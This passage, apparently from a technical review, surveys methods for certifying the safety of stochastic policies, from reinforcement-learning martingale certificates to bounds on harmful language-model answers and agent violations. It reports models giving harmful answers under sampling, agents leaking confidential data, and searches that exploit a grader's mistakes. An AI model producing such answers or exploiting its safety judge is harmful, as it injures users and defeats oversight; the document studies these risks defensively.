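Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run had a three-hour limit. The linear system and the pendulum have only two state variables each. The certified probabilities of 90 to 93 per cent were higher than those from a simpler approach, which trains V only to prove that the system reaches its target and then calculates the limit on risk that V implies. That approach certified 83.4 per cent for the linear system and 47.9 per cent for the pendulum, and it failed on the task with two obstacles. The learner succeeded in repairing poorly trained policies on only two tasks, which took three or four rounds.

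### Certifying higher probabilities

To certify a probability p, V must climb from at most 1 at the start states to at least 1/(1 − p) at the unsafe states. It therefore has to be steep:

L_V ≥ (1/(1 − p) − 1) / (distance from the start states to the unsafe states)

If this distance is 1, L_V is at least 9 for p = 0.9 and at least 999,999 for p = 0.999999. At a start state, V is at most 1 and its expected next value cannot be negative, so the check can succeed only if τ · K is below 1. For p = 0.999999, τ must then be about a millionth or less, and a two-dimensional start region of area 1 would need about 500 billion grid points.

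Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* by training a network to represent the logarithm of V. For p = 0.999999, the logarithm has to rise by only 13.8. For the agent near the edge, the certificate 3¹⁰⁻ˣ is 1 at the start and 59,049 at the edge. It rises by 39,366 between x = 1 and x = 0, but its logarithm rises by 1.1 at every step towards the edge.

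The researchers also tightened the bounds on the Lipschitz constants. Computing a network's smallest valid constant is intractable, so verifiers use upper bounds, and looser bounds require finer grids. Their verifier refines the grid only where doing so could turn a failed check into a successful one. With these changes, they certified success probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent, or a risk of failure of at most one in a million.

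### When the action is drawn

Both methods assume that the policy network outputs one action. If it outputs probabilities for a finite list of actions, the verifier has to bound the average

Σ_a π(a|x) · E[V(next state) | x, a]

for every state x in a cell. Although each step jumps to one action or another, this average changes smoothly if the probabilities and the environment do, so a Lipschitz argument can still work. Between x̃ and a nearby state, each action's outcome changes slightly, and so do the probabilities. If there are two actions with expected next values V₁ and V₂, a shift of Δp in their probabilities changes the average by Δp · (V₁ − V₂). The verifier needs an extra margin for this shift. The margin is largest near danger, where one action may be harmless and the other fatal.

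For the agent near the edge, a softmax policy with a score of z for "away" and 0 for "towards" has a risk of e⁻¹⁰ᶻ from x = 10, or about one in 60,000 at z = 1.1. If z varies from state to state and the verifier can only bound it between 1.0 and 1.2, it has to use the lowest score in every state. The lowest risk bound it can certify is then one in 22,000, even if z is actually 1.2 in every state and the risk is one in 163,000.

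The original loop still works for a Gaussian policy if the verifier treats the action noise as part of the disturbance, but it then has to divide that noise into cells too. For a robot arm with seven joints and ten intervals per joint, the verifier would have to evaluate ten million noise cells at every grid point.

### Ranges of probability

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) presents a method for softmax policies that needs no separate network for V. The method assumes the environment is deterministic, so all randomness after the initial state comes from the policy.

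Their program groups the continuous states into regions and finds the highest and lowest scores that the network gives each action within a region. It finds these with mixed-integer linear programming, an optimization method that can represent each unit of the network exactly, using a variable for whether the unit is on or off. An action's probability is highest when its own score is highest and the other scores are lowest. If the score for "away" is between 1.0 and 1.2 and the score for "towards" is between −0.1 and 0.1, the probability of "away" is between 0.71 and 0.79. This range can be wider than necessary, because the extreme scores may occur in different states.

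If the range for some action is too wide, the program splits the region, using the network's outputs at 1,000 sampled states to decide where to cut. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite model in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. An algorithm then works backwards from the unsafe states, assuming the worst probabilities in each range at every step. This gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps from any start state.

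Bacci and Parker tested the method on three small tasks, with policy networks that had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. They set a limit of three hours, and the horizons were typically the longest they could check in that time:

- **Pendulum, 6 steps.** The bound on the probability of losing control was 0.057, after about 70 minutes.
- **Cruise control, 7 steps.** The bound on the probability of running into the car ahead ranged from 0.031, after 152 minutes, to 0.62, after 29 minutes, depending on the settings.
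- **Bouncing ball, 20 steps.** The agent had to hit a ball often enough to keep it bouncing. For the larger of two start regions, the bound was 0.63 with rectangular regions and 0.0 with octagonal ones. Each run took about half an hour.

In both of these half-hour runs, the program saved time by merging regions that lay inside ones it had already visited. Without merging, rectangular regions gave a bound of 0.006 after 91 minutes. The bound of 0.63 therefore came from a coarse approximation, and a high bound is not in itself evidence of a dangerous policy. Since a softmax policy can draw any action, its risk is exactly zero only if no sequence of 20 actions leads to failure, in which case any other policy would be just as safe over those 20 steps. If the bound of 0.0 is rounded, the policy may still have a small risk.

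### Checking only the most probable action

Some software avoids this work by checking only the most probable action in each state. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that connects trained policies to Storm, a program that calculates probabilities in finite models. The tool queries the network in each state the policy can reach and builds a model of only those states. It accepts policies that sample their actions, but it converts them to policies that always take the most probable action.

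In a later paper, Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, keep every action with a positive probability. If the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, this adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of moving to that state. The researchers compared the two approaches on simplified versions of three games:

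| Game and event | Most probable action only | All actions |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crossing the road safely | 0.7 (2.5 seconds) | 0.7 (11 seconds) |
| Avoidance: colliding within 100 steps | 0.84 (1.5 seconds) | 0.84 (1,325 seconds) |
| Crazy Climber: ever colliding with a falling object | 0.0 (146 seconds) | 1.0 (1,313 seconds) |

In Crazy Climber, the policy never collides if it always takes its most probable action, but it is certain to collide eventually if it samples its actions. This calculation had no time limit, so, as with the agent that has a wall at x = 10, it doesn't show how long the player lasts.

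Checking all actions takes longer because a policy that can sample any of them reaches more states. In Avoidance, the number of states rose from 625 to 15,625. The method only queries the network, so it works for networks of any size, but it requires finite sets of states and actions.

Researchers still use the tool COOL-MC. *COOL-MC* (2026), a paper on bridge maintenance that shares the tool's name, defines a policy as a rule that gives one action for each observation. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to intensive care decisions. If a hospital's software sampled treatments from a policy, checking only the most probable treatment would not cover patients who received a different one.

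A result for the most probable action applies exactly if the deployed system always takes that action, as a softmax policy does when its temperature is set to zero. It also gives some information about the sampled policy if the other actions are rare. Suppose the most probable action has probability at least 1 − η in every state that these actions can lead to. The sampled policy then makes the same choices for T steps with probability at least (1 − η)ᵀ, so

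risk of the sampled policy ≤ risk with the most probable actions + 1 − (1 − η)ᵀ

With η = 0.000001 and T = 1,000 steps, sampling adds at most 0.001 to the risk. For the agent near the edge, η is 1/4, so the bound reaches 0.94 after only ten steps and is useless. Sampling can also make a policy safer than always taking its most probable action. If a policy chooses a fatal action with probability 0.51 and a safe one otherwise, checking only the most probable action gives a risk of 1, while sampling one action has a risk of 0.51.

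### Systems known only through samples

All these methods need a model of the environment. *PAS* (Singh and Easwaran, 2024) requires only a simulator that returns trajectories and a cost for each step. The simulator runs the policy with its random draws, so the trajectories reflect the policy's probabilities if the sampling settings match those used in deployment.

Singh and Easwaran look for a region of states in which the total cost of a trajectory stays below a limit with probability at least 1 − ε. Checking this condition directly requires knowing the distribution of trajectories, so scenario optimization replaces it with one condition for each of N sampled trajectories. The optimization then finds the best region that meets these conditions, though it may discard a few trajectories that violate the limit. A theorem converts N, the number of discarded trajectories and the number of adjustable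 parameters into a value of ε that holds with confidence 1 − β. More parameters require more data, because a flexible function can fit the sample without fitting new trajectories.

Such guarantees are called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). "Approximately" refers to the small risk ε, and "probably" to the confidence 1 − β. An evaluator who needs only the failure rate, and not a region or a function V, can estimate it by counting failures in independent runs, as in tests of language models.

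The resulting bounds can be loose. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot and used 1,000 trajectories to bound its probability of breaking its safety constraint. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the probability was between 0.11 and 0.41. After further training that concentrated on doubtful states, the range was 0.09 to 0.18.

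Even these figures may be too optimistic. For a function with one parameter and a sample with no violations, the researchers' formula gives a risk of zero, but the theorem they derive it from gives 0.007 for 1,000 trajectories. They also assume that training trajectories are representative of deployment. They call this assumption "trivial", but in their introduction they list differences between training and deployment among the obstacles to safety.

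A developer who updates a policy normally has to collect new data to bound its risk. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) instead bounds the risk of a new policy by comparing it with a base policy whose risk is already bounded from data. The probability of a trajectory contains one factor of π(a|s) for each step. If the new policy never makes an action more than ρ times as likely as the base policy does, no event within T steps can become more than ρᵀ times as likely. With ρ = 1.01 and T = 100, a certified risk of 0.001 rises to at most 0.0027. With ρ = 1.1, the multiplier is about 14,000, so the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

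### Unpacking a nested guarantee

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, consider systems in which both the dynamics and the distribution of the disturbances are unknown. In one example with two state variables, their guarantee has this form:

P_data( if the procedure accepts, then P_x( P_d(the next state is safe) ≥ 0.95 ) ≥ 0.95 ) ≥ 0.999999

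The innermost probability, P_d, is over the disturbance in a single step, including the policy's draw if the policy is sampled. P_x is the share of the safe region made up of states with at least a 95 per cent chance of remaining safe for one more step. The outermost probability is the confidence. If a system did not meet this standard, the procedure would accept it for at most one data set in a million.

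The data are 15,053 randomly chosen states, each with one observed next state. The procedure looks for a barrier function that meets its condition for every pair, and accepts only if it finds one. The required number of pairs is

N ≥ 2/(α₁α₂) · (ln(1/δ) + m + 1)

where α₁ and α₂ are the two tolerances of 0.05, δ is one in a million and m = 4 is the number of parameters in the barrier function. With this many pairs, scenario theory limits the share of all possible pairs that violate the condition to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If more than 5 per cent of states each had a risk above 5 per cent, the overall share would be higher than that. Tightening both tolerances to 0.001 would require about 38 million pairs.

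Drawing several next states from each sampled state gives a better guarantee for the same number of sampled states. With 1,000 states and one draw from each, at least 80 per cent of states have at least an 80 per cent chance of staying safe. With ten draws from each, the guaranteed chance rises to 96 per cent. Repeated draws are easy in a simulator that can return to the same state.

The guarantee covers only one step, and up to 5 per cent of the safe region may be deadly. Wu and colleagues suggest applying it again at each step to monitor a running system. But P_x measures the size of the dangerous part of the region, not how often the system goes there. For example, an agent might start at any of the 20 positions from x = 1 to x = 20 and always walk towards the edge. It is certain to survive the next step at 19 of those positions, so it meets the 95 per cent standard, yet it always falls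 within 20 steps.

Wu and colleagues' later method, for infinite horizons, can chain one-step bounds together because those bounds hold for all the relevant states at once. Like their finite-horizon method, it requires known dynamics and leaves only the distribution of the disturbances unknown.

Nested guarantees are easy to get wrong. The 2025 paper corrects a theorem from a 2020 paper with which it shares two authors. The earlier proof used the same samples for both the inner and the outer probability, which invalidated its guarantee. The 2025 paper also questions a step in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* and two related papers. Those papers use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the error of a sample average for a function chosen in advance, so it does not automatically apply to a certificate fitted to the data. A developer can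 avoid this problem by fitting V to one set of data and testing it on another.

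## Generated text as a random process

Language models fit the framework of states, actions and policies with little change. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The environment only appends that token, so as long as the model only writes text, all the randomness comes from sampling from the policy, whose probabilities the software computes exactly. Text is hard to analyze because there are so many possible states.

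### The probability of eventual harm

Unlike a crashed drone, a chatbot can keep going after a harmful sentence, so *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) requires every continuation of a harmful text to count as harmful too. Real judges don't always follow this rule. A judge might reject an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, then accept it once the next sentence corrects the mistake. An evaluator can still meet the requirement by treating a text as harmful once the judge rejects it, whatever comes later.

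Let h(s) be the probability that the finished text will be harmful, given the text s so far. It is 1 if s is already harmful and 0 if s is finished and harmless. In all other cases it is an average over the next token v:

h(s) = Σ_v π(v|s) · h(sv)

Here sv is the text s followed by v. The right-hand side is the expected next value of h, so h is a martingale. Like any exact risk, h is also the best possible certificate.

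Suppose a model opens its answer to some request with a refusal 99 per cent of the time, after which the probability of harm, h, is 0.0001. The other 1 per cent of the time it opens with "Sure", and h is then 0.9. Before the first token, h is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0091. The first token either lowers h to 0.0001 or multiplies it by about 100, but its expected value is still 0.0091. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the model ever writes a text from which harm is at least 50 per cent likely is at most 0.0091/0.5, or about 0.018.

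Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*, study a different martingale. At each step they compare the token the model sampled with the probabilities it gave to all tokens, and they add up the differences over the text. The expected change in this total is zero for any model that samples from the probabilities it reports, however harmful its answers are, so the total cannot bound harm. The total might help to check that the software does sample from those probabilities, as any calculation of h assumes.

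### Too many texts to tabulate

Suppose the agent near the edge writes down each step as a letter, A for "away" and T for "towards". A hundred steps can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different texts. But until the agent falls, its risk of falling depends only on its position x, which is 10 plus the number of As minus the number of Ts, so 3⁻ˣ gives the risk for every text. Nobody knows a comparable summary for the texts of a language model.

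Without one, a table of h needs a separate entry for every text. A vocabulary of |V| tokens and a length of L allow up to |V|ᴸ finished texts, which is about 10⁶⁰¹ for 50,000 tokens and a length of 128. Keeping only the ten most likely tokens at each step still leaves up to 10¹²⁸ texts.

Developers can train a neural network, often called a critic, to estimate h from examples. The critic's output is a certificate only if it meets the supermartingale conditions for every text the policy can produce. The verifiers described earlier check a grid of states and rely on nearby states behaving alike. That assumption can fail for text, because changing one word can turn a safe instruction into a dangerous one.

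A critic can also be accurate nearly all the time and still greatly understate the risk. In the example above, a critic that gives 0.0001 after either opening is correct for 99 per cent of first tokens. If it also gives 0.0001 for the prompt, the true risk is 91 times its estimate.

A statistical bound on the whole system does not require trusting the critic on each text. *C-SafeGen* (2026) defines the risk of an answer as 1 minus the "safe" score from a guardrail model, a network trained to classify outputs, and computes an upper bound on this risk that holds with high confidence for a given way of generating text. Because the guardrail model's scores define the risk, its mistakes about what is harmful also affect what the bound covers.

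### What truncation and token masks can guarantee

At any temperature above zero, a softmax policy without truncation can produce every text of the permitted length, including harmful ones. Lowering the temperature only makes some texts less likely. In the example, lowering it from 1 to 0.7 would reduce the probability of opening with "Sure" from 1 per cent to about 0.14 per cent.

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. Like top-p sampling, it can remove a harmful text from the support, but only because of how the text's tokens rank. Suppose the refusals all start with the same token, which has a probability of 0.99. Top-p sampling at 0.9 then drops "Sure", but top-k sampling with k = 20 keeps it if it ranks among the first 20, however improbable it is. In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues found an odd token that was very improbable but consistently ranked among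 the top ten, and the model gave harmful answers after drawing it.

Truncation can also raise the risk, because the software scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model opens with a harmful answer 40 per cent of the time and divides the other 60 per cent equally among 30 differently worded refusals. Top-k sampling with k = 20 keeps the harmful opening and 19 of the refusals, so the probability of the harmful opening rises to 0.40/0.78, or 51 per cent.

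A token mask, by contrast, removes tokens because of what they would add to the text. Before each draw, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted text and sets the probability of the rest to zero. The rules are often a grammar, such as one that forces the output to be valid JSON, a data format that programs can read. Forbidding "towards" at x = 1 is a very simple mask.

A mask can guarantee properties that a program can decide exactly from the text. It can ensure that a payment order names a recipient on an approved list, that the amount is at most 100 euros, or that a particular phrase never appears. Such a mask meets the support condition by construction, so the guarantee holds for every draw and for any model. The program must check characters as well as whole tokens, because a model can produce a forbidden phrase by combining several tokens. It must also track the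 length limit, or the output may stop before the last bracket closes.

Masks cannot reliably control meaning. A model blocked from using a certain phrase can use a synonym, a misspelling or another language. A mask on software commands controls only their wording, so a permitted command can still delete the wrong file.

Masking can also distort the model's answers. Suppose 90 per cent of answers start with token A and the rest start with token B. Only one in 100 of the answers starting with A is permitted, while all those starting with B are. The mask allows both tokens because each can lead to a permitted answer. So 90 per cent of answers still start with A, and the mask then forces them into an unusual ending. If the software instead drew complete answers and discarded the forbidden ones, only about 8 per cent of the remaining answers would start with A.

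### An almost-sure theorem for language models

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a method that aims for an almost-sure guarantee about the content of answers. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and chooses among possible continuations as the model generates text. A journal version followed in 2026 as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*.

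A trained cost model gives each new piece of text a safety cost, and the discounted total must not exceed a budget d. The method adds the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at z₀ = d and changes with each token according to

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cost of the new token) / γ

Dividing by the discount factor γ compensates for the lower weight of later costs. With d = 10 and γ = 0.999, the values in the paper's experiments, successive costs of 3, 4 and 2 would reduce z from 10 to 7.01, then 3.01, then 1.01.

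Each answer also has a task cost, which is lower for more helpful answers. Ji and colleagues replace this cost with infinity whenever z is zero or less. They prove that if an optimal policy for the new cost exists and has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget almost surely, because any positive probability of exceeding the budget would make its expected cost infinite.

The theorem is correct, but its condition, a finite expected cost, already implies that the policy stays within the budget with probability one. The theorem therefore guarantees safety only if such a policy exists. A chatbot usually has one, because it can refuse or stop at once, provided the cost model counts those responses as safe. Finding the optimal policy is harder, and the theorem does not apply to a policy that is only close to optimal.

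A computer must also use a finite penalty n instead of an infinite one, which permits some risk. Suppose task costs lie between 0 and 10 and some policy is certain to stay within the budget. Ignoring the discount, the optimal policy for penalty n has a total expected cost of at most 10, so it exceeds the budget with probability at most 10/n. This bound approaches zero as n grows but stays above zero for any finite n.

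In practice, InferenceGuard runs an approximate search. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the 32 with the best scores, and repeats this until the answers are complete. In one version, a critic with about 0.7 billion parameters estimates the probability that the budget will last to the end. If the estimate is above 0.5, the search ranks the continuation by its predicted task cost alone, so a continuation with an estimated 51 per cent chance of staying within budget can rank above one with a 99.9 per cent chance. If no continuation passes this threshold, the search tries once more with different tokens. If that fails too, it carries on with continuations that did not pass.

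The researchers tested the method on two models with seven billion parameters, using prompts from a public safety data set. This table shows the share of answers within the budget:

| Method | Alpaca (no safety training) | Beaver (safety-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 29.47% | 75.89% |
| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14% | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 100% |

These are large improvements, but answers took 71 seconds instead of 1.1 for Alpaca and 39 instead of 1.2 for Beaver. About 9 per cent of Alpaca's answers still exceeded the budget, so the search was not almost surely safe even by its own measure. A simple fix would have been to print a fixed refusal that the cost model accepts, or nothing at all, whenever no finished answer was within the budget. Alpaca would then have scored 100 per cent by construction, with a refusal for about one prompt in eleven.

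"Safe" here means that the learned cost is at most 10. The theory assumes that costs are never negative, so once an answer's running total exceeds 10, it stays above 10. In the experiments, however, the average costs were negative (−1.01 for Alpaca and −2.94 for Beaver with the critic). With negative costs, harmless sentences can offset a harmful one, so an answer whose running total rises to 12 and then falls to 8 would pass a check of its final total.

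The same cost model also guided the search and graded the results. Suppose it wrongly accepts one harmful answer in 100, independently each time. Its chance of accepting at least one of 128 harmful candidates is then 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or 72 per cent. A search for low-cost answers will tend to find such mistakes, and the grader will repeat them. Another method in the comparison used the cost model to help choose each token. It scored 98.4 per cent on Beaver, but its answers were often barely grammatical and earned almost no reward for helpfulness.

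Even for the learned cost, a result of 100 per cent on a finite test does not rule out failures. If the researchers drew one answer for each of the data set's 3,400 test samples and none exceeded the budget, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the average failure rate over similar prompts is below about 0.09 per cent. This excludes an average rate of one in 100 but not one in 10,000, and it does not bound the rate for any single prompt.

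### Adding up the harm in part of the tree

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token. An answer's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path. The prompt's h is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful answers. Computing the full sum is impossible, but the sum over the harmful answers in any part of the tree is a lower bound on h. Nazeri and colleagues search for the parts where this sum is large. Unlike most statistical bounds, theirs holds with certainty, given the judge's labels.

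To guide the search, the method first compares the model's average internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses. The difference gives a direction associated with harm. The search then repeatedly extends the text that best combines a high probability with activations pointing in that direction. When the judge labels a text harmful, the program adds the text's probability to the total and stops extending it, because every continuation also counts as harmful. The program uses half of its computing budget to follow promising texts to the end, always choosing the most likely next token.

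The bound is valid even if the activations are a poor guide to harm. With a poor guide, the search explores the wrong branches, so the program finds less harm and the bound is lower than it could have been. But an error in a critic used as a certificate can make the bound false.

The researchers compared their method with ordinary sampling on four requests for dangerous or illegal information. Each method could generate only 1,000 tokens, enough for about a dozen to a hundred answers, depending on their length. Sampling found no harmful answers at all, so its 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown proportion, always started at zero. These are the results for one request to Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, using the ten most likely tokens at each step:

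| Temperature | Interval from sampling | Exact lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.038 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 0.4 | 0 to 0.042 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.6 | 0 to 0.047 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.8 | 0 to 0.049 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.0 | 0 to 0.052 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The lower bound falls slightly between temperatures 0.8 and 1.0, but the true risk may not, since the bound counts only the harm the search found. The figures apply to the model with this truncation, and a different value of k would give a different policy.

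Any positive lower bound disproves a claim of almost-sure safety, but its practical importance depends on its size. With a bound of 6 × 10⁻⁷, ten million answers to the same prompt would contain at least six harmful ones on average. The smallest positive bound in the experiments was 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴. If that were the true risk, a model producing a billion answers per second for the age of the universe would almost certainly never give a harmful one.

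For three of the requests, the judge was a short list of forbidden phrases. A token mask could block those phrases and reduce the measured risk to exactly zero, but the model could still give the same information in other words.

The tree also provides an upper bound, because any answer known to be harmless cannot contribute to h:

harmful probability found ≤ h ≤ 1 − harmless probability found

The upper bound is usually close to 1 because there are too many possible answers for the search to check. The search can close a whole branch as soon as a text is harmful, but it has to follow a harmless text to the end because later tokens may make it harmful. If the model's uncertainty averages half a bit per token, as when it chooses between two equally likely tokens at every second step, there are about 2⁶⁴ likely answers of 128 tokens. The upper bound is informative only when a few answers have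 nearly all the probability. For example, if one fixed refusal has probability 0.999, the risk is at most 0.001.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, keep the most likely tokens at each step until their probabilities add up to at least α, and send all other tokens to a state called "unknown". After L tokens, the sequences they keep have a total probability of at least αᴸ. With α = 0.95 and L = 128, this bound is 0.0014, so the guarantee allows more than 99.8 per cent of the probability to be unknown. Guaranteeing a total of 0.99 at this length would require an α of about 0.9999. They also limit the number of tokens kept at each step, and if they reach that limit before the probabilities add up to α, the αᴸ guarantee no longer holds.

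The probability of a harmful answer can be informative even when a model's most likely answer is a refusal. For 100 harmful requests, the most likely answer from each of four models was always a refusal, but Kapoor and colleagues found that the probability of a harmful answer was 0.004 for two sizes of Qwen2.5 and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. A test that used only the most likely answer would have rated these models equally safe.

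### Searching an agent's likely trajectories

When a language model can use tools, a trajectory also includes what the tools return, and the tree has far more levels. Lin and colleagues search only trajectories whose probability is above a cutoff. For a trajectory of n tokens, the cutoff is a fraction ε of the expected probability of the first n tokens of a random trajectory. A fixed cutoff would exclude every long trajectory, since each extra token lowers the probability. The safety score is the share of the total probability of the trajectories above the cutoff that belongs to safe ones.

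A complete search can return a perfect score without covering most of what the agent does. Suppose that at each of 100 steps the model draws a common token with probability 0.9 or a rare one with probability 0.1. The expected probability of a trajectory is then 0.82¹⁰⁰, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. Trajectories with unusually few rare tokens account for most of this average. A trajectory with ten rare tokens, the average number, has a probability of only 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. With ε = 0.001, the search would cover trajectories with up to seven rare tokens, which make up only 21 per cent of the total probability, so a score of 1 would leave the other 79 per cent untested.

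The search is also incomplete. It extends trajectories by sampled chunks of four tokens, tries at most ten chunks at each point, and stops after 600 seconds per prompt. It also targets unsafe branches. The resulting score is useful for comparing models under the same settings, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on an agent's risk.

Llama-3.1 70B, the largest of the four tested models, had an average score of 0.88 on prompts where every model's most likely run was safe. The search therefore found unsafe runs that the usual test missed. Each such run is solid evidence because anyone can inspect it. If the tools respond as they did in the test, the run's probability is also a lower bound on the agent's risk.

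### An agent with five states

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) make the calculation manageable by discarding nearly all of the text. They describe an agent by the most sensitive data it has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules sort the 60 combinations into five levels, from "safe" to "violated". For example, an agent that reads confidential data and then sends an email reaches "violated".

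They ran the model Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated tasks and used 285 of the runs to estimate how often an agent moves from one level to another in a single step:

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
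| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With five states, we can compute h exactly. For instance, the probability of a violation within five steps is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 0.30, starting from "critical" and 0.46 starting from "mild".

Given unlimited time, the probability of a violation is 1 from every level, because the model has no state for a finished task and an agent can only stay where it is or move closer to a violation. According to the table, an agent that starts at "safe" takes about 14 steps on average to reach a violation, but the recorded runs averaged 8.3 steps, and 171 of the 357 ended without one. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish their tasks and stop, and they base their predictions on five steps.

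More seriously, the level leaves out relevant parts of the past. The calculation assumes that the next level depends only on the present one, but a statistical test clearly rejected this. In the table, "mild" appears more dangerous than "critical" because the table mixes different kinds of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at "mild" had an 85 per cent chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5 per cent from any level. The 46 per cent for "mild" describes neither group, so it cannot serve as an upper bound on the risk of a particular agent.

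Separate tables for each kind of task worked well for raising alarms, which only requires distinguishing riskier situations from safer ones. In test runs, the alarm sounded before 36 of 38 violations and in 4 of the 34 runs without a violation. But the rules are based only on which tools and files an agent uses, so an agent that removed all the confidential details before sending its email would still count as having leaked them.

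## Bounding harmful outputs by sampling

The tree search of Nazeri and colleagues can prove a lower bound on a model's risk, but a safety certificate needs an upper bound. The usual way to get one is to generate many answers and count the harmful ones. This requires no access to the model's weights and no function V, but it can take a very large number of answers.

### Counting failures

A statistical certificate for a language model takes six steps:

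1. Fix the prompt, or the distribution from which the test will draw prompts.
2. Fix the policy: the model version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the temperature, the truncation and the maximum length.
3. Fix the judge, including the score above which an answer counts as harmful.
4. Choose the confidence 1 − β and the number of samples n.
5. Draw n prompts independently, generate one answer to each, and count the number k that the judge labels harmful.
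6. Compute the Clopper-Pearson upper bound.

The bound is the value of p for which k or fewer harmful answers would occur with probability exactly β:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n,i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = β

If the true risk is above some level, the probability of getting a count low enough to put the bound below that level is at most β. The bound therefore holds with confidence 1 − β.

When no answer is harmful, only the first term remains, so (1 − p)ⁿ = β and

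p = 1 − β^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/β)/n

For 95 per cent confidence, ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3, so if none of n samples is harmful, the upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer is about 3/n. One harmful answer among the n samples raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and ten raise it to about 17/n.

The next table shows how many clean samples different limits require. The last column assumes about 1,800 tokens per tested answer, including the text the judge reads and writes, as in Broadwater (2026), *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*.

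| Risk limit | Clean samples, 95% confidence | Clean samples, 99% confidence | Tokens at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 5.4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 54 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 540 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 5.4 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 54 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 540 billion |
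| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 5.4 trillion |

A risk limit ten times lower always needs ten times as many samples, while raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9999 per cent needs less than five times as many.

The evaluator has to choose n before the test, because stopping when the results look good makes the bound wrong more often than β allows. Broadwater found that estimated failure rates settled after 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and suggests stopping once they do. This may be enough for comparing models, but an estimate that has settled at zero after 50 samples is consistent with a risk of almost 6 per cent. The samples must also be independent, and Broadwater warns that answers from a live service may be correlated, for example because of temporary faults.

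### One prompt or many

Repeatedly sampling answers to one prompt c bounds Q(c), the probability that an answer to c is harmful. If a new prompt is drawn for every answer, the samples bound only the average of Q(c) over prompts.

Many tests draw several answers to each prompt in a fixed set. Broadwater took 90 prompts from a safety benchmark and drew 100 answers to each at temperature 0, or 9,000 per model. If all 9,000 had been harmless, the average risk over those 90 prompts would have been below 3/9,000, or about one in 3,000. For new prompts from the same source, the bound would be only about 3/90, or one in 30, because the test contains 90 independent prompts. If 3 per cent of the prompts in the source always led to harm, 90 random draws would miss all of them about 6 per cent of the time, no matter how many answers the evaluator drew to each.

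### Greedy answers and repeated sampling

Many safety tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared this with repeated sampling. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around that training. For each request, they generated one greedy answer and 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

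| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe in the greedy test. With a few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but this order reversed after about 1,000 samples.

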